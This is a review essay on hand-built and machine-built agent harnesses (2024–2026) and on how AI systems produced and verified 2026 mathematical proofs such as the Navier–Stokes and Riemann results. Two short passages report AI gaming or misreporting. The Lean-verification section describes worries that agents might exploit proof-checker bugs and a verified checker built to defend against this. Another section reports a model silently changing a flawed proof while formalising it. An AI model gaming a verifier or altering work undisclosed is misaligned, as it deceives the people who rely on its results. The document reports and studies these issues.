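*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) shows that the measured benefit of a harness depends on the test. Its harness, which divides work into sessions that solve, review and verify, produced Lean proofs of all six 2026 olympiad problems. But by then GPT-5.6 Sol could already score the full 42 points with little more than a way to submit its answers. On Lean-Eval, a set of 304 formal problems, the harness raised GPT-5.6's result from the official 112 to 251.

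## Hand-built and machine-built harnesses for agents, 2024 to 2026

The best models now get full marks on olympiad problems, but a harness can help more with longer jobs, such as repairing software or building a machine-learning system. These jobs also require a model to act, see the result and act again, so the harness has to connect the model to a computer as well as organise its reasoning.

### Repairing a software fault with and without fixed stages

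Suppose a user reports that a calendar program rejects 29 February 2000. The code treats every year divisible by 100 as an ordinary year, but years divisible by 400 are leap years. A minimal agent could find and fix this fault with a short loop:

1. The harness sends the model the report and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model replies with a command for the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer.
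3. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the record.
4. The harness returns to step 1, unless the model has declared the job finished.

The model might search the code for the word "leap", read the function it finds, change one line and run the program on a few dates. Nobody prescribed this order, so if the function is correct, the model can look elsewhere.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, describes the 2024 system Agentless as a fixed pipeline that locates a fault, repairs it and validates the repair. People chose these stages, and the model carries out each one. The model doesn't have to plan, but if it locates the fault wrongly, the later stages fail too.

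SWE-agent, also from 2024, lets the model choose its next action but provides specially designed commands for navigating the code and editing files. The SWE-agent team later recalled that models of that period were good at chatting and not much else, so harnesses had to be complicated to get useful work from them. By 2025 developers were training models to write code as agents, and the team asked how simple a harness could be. Its answer, mini-SWE-agent, has a core loop of about 100 lines. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), the harness has only one tool, the shell, and extracts commands from the model's ordinary text.

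The team tested mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that people had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed 65% of them, compared with the 70% Anthropic had reported for the same model in its own unpublished harness. With the later Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent scored 74%, according to the SWE-agent project page.

The five-point gap between the two Sonnet scores could come from better design or more computation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* warns against reading developers' own scores as controlled comparisons. SWE-bench therefore also publishes a ranking in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it cannot show how much a better harness would add.

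### Testing one model in several harnesses

The right experiment compares harnesses on one model, then repeats the comparison on a stronger model to see whether the difference shrinks. Some invented scores show how the size of the difference can mislead:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 30% | 80% |
| Elaborate harness | 51% | 86% |
| Difference in points | 21 | 6 |
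| Share of failures prevented | 30% | 30% |

The difference falls from 21 points to 6 only because the stronger model fails less often. The elaborate harness prevents 30% of the failures with both models. If better models were learning to do what the harness does, that share should fall too.

Comparisons between harnesses also have to match inference compute. Two harnesses with the same time limit can use very different numbers of tokens, so which one wins can depend on whether time or tokens are matched.

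*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the best open-source harnesses, all using the older model GPT-4o, on the 300 faults of SWE-bench Lite. The best harness repaired 147 faults, and the other four repaired between 102 and 119 each. Together the five repaired 184 different faults, but only 52 were repaired by every harness.

Hao and colleagues conclude that many apparent limits of the model are limits of the harness. The lead of 147 over 119 suggests that the choice of harness mattered for GPT-4o, although the harnesses may have used different amounts of computation. The combined total is weaker evidence, because five attempts usually beat one even in the same harness, as Brown and colleagues had found on the same benchmark. The study did not compare that total with five runs of the best harness. It also used only one model, so it cannot show a trend.

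### One long session against search trees and teams

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) came much closer to the right experiment. The agents built machine-learning systems for past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. An agent earned a medal if its predictions would have placed high enough among the human entries. Every agent had one A100 graphics chip, and most experiments used the model GLM 5.2.

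Direct access to a computer made the largest difference. Without it, the model wrote a complete program from a description of the data, and the harness ran it and sent back any error. With it, the model could look at the data, run code and fix problems as it went. The strong models improved greatly, and even the weaker Gemma 4 improved.

The choice of search strategy made little difference. Depending on the strategy, the harness started each new attempt from the latest solution, from the best one so far, from one picked by a formula that also favours neglected options, or from scratch. Over 24 hours, the largest average difference between any two strategies was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

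The researchers then removed the outer search altogether. Their simplest agent, Malena, works in one session for the whole 24 hours, and the harness only prompts it to continue when it stops. Malena won medals more often than any of the search strategies. Adding more agents brought no improvement in a smaller test on 14 competitions:

| Arrangement | Medal rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
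| One session | 55.7% | 48.2–62.9% |
| One session, encouraged to delegate work | 45.2% | 38.1–54.8% |
| Three independent sessions | 52.4% | 42.8–61.9% |
| Three sessions that exchange messages | 33.3% | 23.8–40.5% |

The three sessions shared one machine, so they may have slowed each other down. Three agents on one chip are also a poor guide to much larger agent teams, such as those behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

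Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published harnesses, using the same models, hardware and time limit. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of competitions and the best rival in 47.1%. No rival was significantly better than Malena with any of the strong models. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, a harness built around tree search had a higher average than Malena, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers see an echo of the bitter lesson in these results, since they think weaker models still benefit from a prescribed workflow, but training models to work as coding agents gradually replaces that workflow.

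The agents' logs support that explanation. Malena usually built one working system, then spent the rest of the day varying parts of the code and testing the results, reusing data processing and trained models from earlier attempts. It tried relatively unusual techniques, and towards the end it focused more on raising its score. Other harnesses impose this kind of search on the agent.

For runs of equal length, Malena's model costs came to about $12.12 per run, compared with $1.95 for one of the rival harnesses. Malena keeps its whole history in one growing conversation, which the model has to process again at every turn. Renting the chip for a day costs between $24 and $85, so Malena's total cost was about 12% to 39% higher. Someone who pays mainly for tokens could still reasonably prefer the rival.

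Malena does have a hand-built harness, which consists of a shell, a way to submit predictions, a clock and tools for running jobs in the background. These let the model act and check what resources it has, without prescribing how to build a machine-learning system. The study is therefore strong evidence against hand-designed procedures for this kind of work, and equally strong evidence that access to tools matters.

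Changes to a single harness over time can also add little. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding harness Qwen Code with one unchanged model, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Brilliantov and colleagues report no statistically significant improvement. Each task is worth two percentage points, so a small gain would have been hard to detect.

### SimpleEvol and the value of a better model

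The test on Kaggle competitions compared harnesses one model at a time, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, tried to measure directly how much each harness gains as models improve. Their task was heuristic design, in which a model writes a rule of thumb for a hard optimisation problem. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, the rule chooses the next city to visit. A program then measures how much longer the rule's tours are than near-optimal ones.

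Most harnesses for this task imitate evolution. They keep a population of rules and have the model combine or mutate them in ways people have specified. SimpleEvol keeps a single line of development, in which the model proposes a rule, receives its score, running time and any errors, and then proposes another. From time to time, the model condenses the history into notes.

Zhu and colleagues gave each harness a "handcraftedness" score:

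handcraftedness = M + K + log₁₀(1 + Q)

M is the number of components that decide which candidate goes to the model next, K is the number of kinds of request to the model, and Q is the total number of calls. The harness EoH has two such components, four kinds of request and 828 calls, which gives 2 + 4 + log₁₀(828) ≈ 8.9. The researchers then ran each harness with ten models and fitted a line relating its performance to the models' scores on general tests. A steeper line means the harness gains more from a better model.

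| Harness | Handcraftedness | Slope, travelling salesman | Slope, vehicle routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |

The order matches the bitter lesson's prediction, since harnesses with less human design have steeper slopes. But the slopes partly reflect the study's performance measure, which is roughly 1 divided by the gap from the reference solution. Suppose one harness leaves gaps of 20% with a weak model and 10% with a strong one, while another leaves 10% and 5%. The second harness's gap is half as large with both models, so its relative advantage hasn't grown. Yet its measured performance rises from 10 to 20, while the first's rises from 5 to 10, so its slope is twice as steep.

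Comparisons between methods using the same model are more convincing. When using weaker models, SimpleEvol was only competitive with its rivals, but it came first more often with stronger ones, especially on vehicle routing. With GPT-5 mini, its rules left a gap of 4.8% on tours of 50 cities, compared with 5.5% for the best rival. GPT-5 mini was the strongest model tested, but it is well behind the best models of late 2026.

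SimpleEvol's remaining structure improved its results considerably. When the researchers stopped showing the model its best rule so far, the gap rose from 10.0% to 14.6% on the travelling salesman problem and from 3.1% to 11.5% on vehicle routing. Removing the condensed notes also worsened results. They ran these tests with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, so a stronger one might depend less on reminders of what had worked.

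### Procedures that still helped strong agents

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of interactive visual puzzles whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. Agents score higher when they complete levels in few actions relative to the number human players take. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested four versions of an agent on the benchmark's 25 public games.

The basic version could write programs and files and was told only to continue until it finished. A second version was told to stop and report whenever it was unsure. A script replied to these reports, which no person read, with a fixed reminder of the goal and an instruction to carry on. A third version added a script that restarted a level after the agent lost. The last version was specialised for ARC-AGI-3. It sorted observations by level and attempt, managed restarts, and required the model to maintain a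 written description of how the game worked.

| Model and reasoning effort | Basic | Stop and report | With scripted restarts | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The specialised harness led the stop-and-report version by about 18 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort and by about 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. However, it recovered 28% of the points that the general agent had missed with GPT-5.5 and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the smaller lead alone is weak evidence that the harness is becoming unnecessary.

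The specialised harness gave the model no rules or solutions, and even the convention about restarting was in the instructions every version received. The model had the information and could have organised its own notes, but it used them less effectively on its own than with the script. This is evidence against the idea that a capable model will always build whatever procedure it needs.

Extra computation may account for some of the gain. The specialised harness used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the stop-and-report version with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and about 1.5 times as many with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, by Rodionov's weighted count. The study did not match token use, and each average comes from only two or three runs. The model also mattered far more than the harness. Moving from the weakest setting to the strongest raised the stop-and-report agent's score by 56 points.

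The instruction to stop and report is a small piece of human design that Rodionov developed on ARC-AGI-3. It also raised scores in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but on practical command-line tasks its effects ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* that an imposed procedure can help or hurt depending on what it requires. Their agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, chose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000, and the researchers tested an image-and-text model trained on them. Without advice, the agent mostly adjusted the proportions of different sources. Lists of other strategies and summaries of research papers changed its written plans more than its actions.

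Two stricter procedures changed the agent's behaviour. The first required it to cite evidence and state a hypothesis before each attempt, and its average score fell from 33.7 to 32.9. Under the second, which required it to adapt a published method each time, its best score rose from 34.0 to 34.9 because it tried a kind of selection it had not reached on its own. The average rose only from 33.7 to 34.0, and with three sessions per condition that difference could be chance. This second procedure seems to have made the search broader and riskier, which is useful to someone who can run several sessions and keep the best.

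### What engineers report

Engineers who build agents often describe removing structure as models improve. Lance Martin gave a detailed account in July 2025. In 2024 he had built a system that wrote research reports. One model call split the request into sections, and separate workers researched and wrote the sections in parallel. He avoided tool calling because models were unreliable at it at the time.

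A few months later, models had become much better at calling tools, but Martin's design could not take advantage of this. He rebuilt the system as a team of agents but still had each agent write its own section, so the reports remained disjointed. They improved only when he moved all the writing to a single final step. Martin concluded that engineers should record which model weaknesses their structure compensates for, check whether those weaknesses remain as models improve, and make the structure easy to remove.

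This is one person's account of one system, and the models, tools and design all changed together. It is still useful for showing how a workaround for unreliable tool calls kept the system from benefiting when the calls became reliable, as Sutton's argument predicts. The account also shows that people can overlook their own assumptions even when trying to remove them.

Zmiev (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, claims more broadly that each new model makes the previous generation of coding workflows useless, and that engineers keep using them for months afterwards. Zmiev says that, except for people who use small local models, a short request to Claude Code with Opus 5.5 now works better than every elaborate "factory" of agents. The post provides no measurements of its own to support this, and Claude Code is itself a harness that people designed. Zmiev also suggests that such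 factories were arguably unnecessary by the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model still gained seven points from Rodionov's specialised harness. The claim may hold for everyday programming but not for unfamiliar games.

The idea has also reached a wider audience. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, gave his October 2026 post "The Dot and the Swarm" the subtitle "Benefitting from the Bitter Lesson". This popularity reflects what many people see in their work, but it can't replace a comparison of the old and new workflows using the same model.

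### Harnesses that models design

Martin's advice still leaves a person to find and remove the outdated structure. Researchers have also tried giving this work to models. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), or ADAS, represents an agent as a program. A model writes a new program, the system tests it, and high-scoring designs inform the next attempt. According to Hao and colleagues, one such search costs about $500 even with 20 sample tasks, because the system must test every candidate. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies a similar idea to a coding agent that modifies its own code and tests the new versions on programming problems.

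Hao and colleagues' method, ReCreate, lets the designing model read a full record of what an agent did, not just a score, and look for the cause of each failure. In one case, agents saved their changes in a way that left the grader with an empty submission. Adding a check just before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. To avoid fixes that suit only one task, the system collects proposals from several tasks and merges those that seem to apply more widely.

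In ReCreate, Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 design harnesses for GPT-5 mini in software, data science, mathematics and digital assistance, using about 20 tasks from each field. Over 13 tests, the new harnesses averaged 66.2%, compared with 60.1% for the best human-designed method and 55.6% for ADAS. The human-designed methods were general ones such as chain of thought and self-criticism, so the result doesn't show that ReCreate beats a specialist's harness. ReCreate also needed a strong model as the designer, since harnesses designed by GPT-5 mini failed to beat the human-designed methods in most fields.

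Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, included a specialist's harness. They also asked strong models to write harnesses for GPT-5.4 mini on four tests about what characters in a story believe or want. Each builder received 195 questions with answers and could test its harness on them. The researchers then measured accuracy on the full set of 3,900 questions.

| Harness for GPT-5.4 mini | Accuracy | Share of errors removed |
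|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | – |
| Written by a model, average of 57 runs | 76.3% | 54% |
| Written by a model, best run | 91.2% | 83% |
| Designed by people | 93.9% | 88% |

The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness, so a good harness raised the small model's score more than upgrading to the larger model did. Most of the gain did not come from making the small model think longer. Every harness forced answers into the right format, and 95% sorted questions by the test they came from. About half used ordinary code, rather than the model, to work out some answers. On one test, the answer usually depends on whether a character saw something change, and the wording is so regular that the best builder's harnesses scored 100%.

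Such a harness contains a lot of knowledge about four particular tests and might be useless on a fifth. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) proposes a way to measure this problem. It examines a harness that a search program evolved for repairing software with the small model Qwen3-4B. One rule warned the model whenever a repair added at least 12 lines or deleted at least eight, because successful repairs in the sample had been short. Switching off that rule removed 23% of the harness's gain. Another 23% disappeared when the plain model was given the same inference compute as the harness. The remaining 54% came from more general mechanisms, such as telling the model when an edit had changed nothing. For a larger Qwen model, general mechanisms accounted for 94% of the gain.

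In the study by Qian and colleagues, stronger models gained fewer points from machine-built harnesses. With the same five builders, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 48.8% to 75.0%, and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 76.1% to 87.1%. The harnesses removed a similar share of each model's errors, 51% and 46%, but on two of the four tests they made Gemini slightly worse at something it already did well. *HarnessX* (2026), however, found that its automatic changes to prompts and settings helped with software repair only when the model was strong enough to act on them.

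### Who should find the structure

ADAS and ReCreate roughly follow Sutton's advice to leave the discovery of structure to the system, so these results fit that advice better than they may seem to. The discovery also improves with more computation. In the study by Qian and colleagues, harnesses written by Opus 4.7 raised accuracy to 71.1% when the model wrote them at low reasoning effort and to 85.6% at extra-high effort. The number of times a harness was tested on the sample questions had almost no relation to the final score.

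The same results show that a fixed model can benefit greatly from structure that fits its task, whoever wrote it. They count against a cruder version of the lesson, which holds that building structure around a model is a waste of time because a bigger model will do better without it. The case is similar to Nielsen's pocket calculator, except that a model does the programming.

Machine design changes how quickly structure becomes a burden. Martin needed months to notice that his workflow was out of date. A model that can build a harness from a few dozen examples could rebuild it for each new model and leave out the parts that no longer help. Qian and colleagues saw a little of this, since their builders left more of the reasoning to Gemini 3.5 Flash than to GPT-5.4 mini.

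The human-designed harness still beat the best machine-built one by 2.7 points on the tests about beliefs, even though the machine-built one was the best of 57 runs. The machine-built harness matched it only where code could replace the reasoning, and fell furthest behind on questions about people's goals, for which the builders found no simple rule.

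## How the research proofs of 2026 were produced

Unlike olympiads, open problems in mathematics have no maximum score. In 2026, AI systems solved several that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Many of these results came from a single prompt, one came from about 10,000 agents working together, and another came from a mathematician working closely with a model for weeks. The systems' developers have published very different amounts of detail about their methods.

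### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as continuous. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its Millennium Prize Problems, one of which asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it need not stay smooth. In the proof, a smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion, and a vortex forms that shrinks and speeds up. Its speed grows without limit within a finite time, although the total energy stays finite.

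OpenAI used an internal model that it had been training since 28 August and describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set the model to work on all the Millennium problems still open and on a few other problems. The harness ran many agents at once, in groups. Agents could message others in their group, and all of them could run code and read a cached copy of the internet.

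OpenAI's staff steered the groups in several ways:

1. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups, so that some looked for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a breakdown.
2. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found a breakdown that needs no outside force.
3. They took this success as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
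4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights and share them between groups.
5. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

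The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or about 48,000 tokens per message. NVIDIA's system used about 1/184 as many tokens to find its six olympiad proofs. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, each would have written an average of 13 million tokens, and one agent working at the same speed would have needed a century. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, though the internal model may have cost more or less to run.

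People supplied a procedure for organising the search, but the instructions, as OpenAI describes them, contained no advice on how to build the vortex. People revised this procedure as results came in, so it was a harness but not a pipeline with fixed stages. Their decisions may still have mattered a great deal. The agents did not decide on their own to abandon the other Millennium problems, and nobody has reported what they would have found without the Euler solution or the exchange of insights.

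### Buckmaster and Alpöge's year with commercial models

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released proofs of breakdown for the Euler equations and several related equations, all with a smooth external force. They also used language models, but they themselves guided the models through the mathematics.

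They started from a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. In a post on the day of the announcements, the mathematician Terence Tao described the strategy as repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow (Tao, 2026). The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it dominates the flow, just in time for the next one to be added.

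Keeping the outside force smooth is difficult when there are infinitely many layers. A simpler sum shows how smoothness can fail. The waves sin(2x)/2, sin(4x)/4, sin(8x)/8 and so on are all smooth and keep getting smaller, but each has a slope of 1 at x = 0. The sum of the first thousand therefore has a slope of 1,000 there, and the slope grows with each wave added. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had obtained singularities with a rough force, and Buckmaster and Alpöge found a way to make the force smooth.

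| | OpenAI | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
|---|---|---|
| Models | An unreleased internal model, then GPT-6 Astra for Lean | Claude, and Codex mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Time | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | Almost a year, with a breakthrough on 15 August |
| People's part | Choosing problems, moving agents and sharing insights | Developing a known strategy with the models and reworking their proofs |
| Main results | Navier–Stokes with a force, Euler without one | Euler and related equations with a force |

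The 88 hours that 10,000 agents took can't be compared directly with the year that human guidance took, because the two teams proved different theorems and Buckmaster and Alpöge had weaker models for most of that year. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams also relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work.

The two efforts were also not fully independent. OpenAI later realised that the rumour behind its effort concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had not solved a Millennium problem. Even a mistaken rumour can give a developer a reason to spend millions of dollars on problems that might otherwise look hopeless. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the two sets of proofs differ significantly.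 It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

In November, the human-guided work led to a stronger theorem when Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a Navier–Stokes flow can break down without any outside force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows a route specialists had expected to work. Alpöge and Buckmaster built an approximate solution numerically, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. They again relied heavily on AI, but the general strategy came from human research.

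### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof made with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which encode the distribution of primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ….

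The idea behind the proof goes back to Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement for curves over finite fields. To bound the number of points on such a curve, one constructs a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it vanishes M times over at each point,

number of points ≤ d / M

With d = 1,000 and M = 20, there can be at most 50 points, so a high multiplicity gives a strong bound. For curves, high multiplicity comes from making derivatives vanish, but whole numbers have no obvious derivatives.

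Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and then guiding Claude to a corresponding situation for the real problem. They replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. Each lift would serve as extra multiplicity. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, or about 1,000 lifts when X = 1,000,000. Alpöge says this was one of tens of suggestions that astonished him.

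Alpöge led the work at first, but he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admits to having little mastery of some of the mathematics in the final argument. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. A written version of the argument exceeded 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code.

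Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judges that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. An attempt in August offers some support for this view. According to Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found another new result about the zeta function. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) gives the transcript of the sub-agent that found it, which worked for three and a half hours on instructions from another instance of Claude. The sub-agent found that the suggested approach did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way the instructions had not suggested.

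So Claude could depart from a bad plan without human help, but it reached the full hypothesis only in the later work with Alpöge. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the model may also have improved between August and November. Tao describes the November model as internal. Alpöge's account covers the mathematics in much more detail than the harness or the amount of computation, so we cannot compare that amount with OpenAI's 130 billion tokens.

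### Checks on 17 million lines of Lean

Nobody had to read all 17 million lines to establish that the theorem is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks, all of which the proof passed within about a day:

1. The formal statement means what it should. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which experts had examined. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even integer and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.
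2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own machines.
3. The code proves that statement and not an altered one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent programs compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's code.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted an exported version of it.

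The third check rules out a proof that secretly redefines the zeta function, and the fourth guards against a fault in Lean itself. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that such faults had become a more pressing danger because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

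These checks take little computation compared with finding a proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that con-leche took three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads to check the exported file, which is 62 gigabytes when unpacked.

Much of the original proof's length was also unnecessary. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. The shorter version proves the same five theorems, and six different checkers accepted it. It does not solve the separate problem of how people can understand the argument.

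### Lean's part in finding the proofs

AlphaProof used Lean at every step of its search. No account of the major 2026 results describes anything similar. In OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, the agents finished the proof before GPT-6 Astra began to formalise it. The agents could run code, so they may have used Lean while finding the proof, but OpenAI does not report that they did. The August result on the zeta function was also formalised after it was discovered.

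However, a model can also correct a proof while formalising it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an invalid proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof.

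Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the written version bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean version needs m + 5, because it sums a different series. The Lean lemma is weaker, but it was evidently enough for the final theorem. The researchers claim only that Lean has not checked the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Because the two versions differ, some of the work in those 17 hours must have been mathematics rather than translation.

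Lean probably mattered more to the Riemann proof. Alpöge's wording suggests that the argument came first there too, but no person could have checked a 250,000-page argument for gaps. An exact verifier makes such a proof usable as soon as it exists, so the search can include proofs far longer than any person could write or referee. This fits Sutton's preference for methods that can exploit more computation, because a proof doesn't have to be short or familiar to pass Lean's check.

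Mathlib contains a great deal of mathematics that people formalised by hand, but models now do much of this formalisation. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, so this was purely a test of formalisation.

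### Results from a single prompt, and other discoveries

Most of the year's results needed far fewer than 10,000 agents. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which was that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n. Points spaced one unit apart along a line have n − 1 such pairs. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought no person should get credit for the solution.

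In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that, according to OpenAI, each solution cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge said that the public model Claude Fable reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Alpöge works for an OpenAI competitor, and it is easier to choose solvable problems after somebody has solved them. Still, if another developer's model can reproduce these results with a generic prompt, OpenAI's harness was probably not essential for them.

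OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* followed on 6 October with a much larger release. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, counts 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI provided Lean versions of many of the proofs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. If one prompt is enough to produce a new theorem, very little of the reasoning procedure can have come from a pipeline designed for the problem.

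The accounts of three later results give fewer details about method:

- **Matrix multiplication.** In October OpenAI published a faster way to multiply large matrices, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. The number of operations for two n × n matrices grows as n^(9/4), so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that outside researchers re-proved the faster method and that OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean.
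- **The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture.** This makes predictions about class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). In December a team of Google DeepMind's agents proved one case with an internal version of Gemini 4. According to Radar Digital's report on the announcement, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, and a computer checked the main theorems.
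- **The invariant subspace problem.** Every complex matrix of at least two dimensions maps some smaller, nonzero subspace into itself. Mathematicians had long asked whether the same holds for every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. In December an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, in a paper only five pages long. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer checks.

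Author lists show little about how the work was divided. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has named no human authors on its results since May and that Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. Google DeepMind still names its researchers.

### Unreported failures and missing comparisons

Developers choose which successes to announce, and a list of solved problems gives no success rate. eWeek reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems around the time of the August results, without giving a number. OpenAI's October release did include statistics on how many problems it had attempted.

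In February OpenAI attempted First Proof, a fixed set of ten research problems posed by outside mathematicians. OpenAI (2026) judged that at least five of its attempts had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought a sixth was likely correct, but changed its mind because of the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. The September effort also gives a rough success rate, since OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems and solved one. But it moved agents away from the other five partway through, so those were not full attempts.

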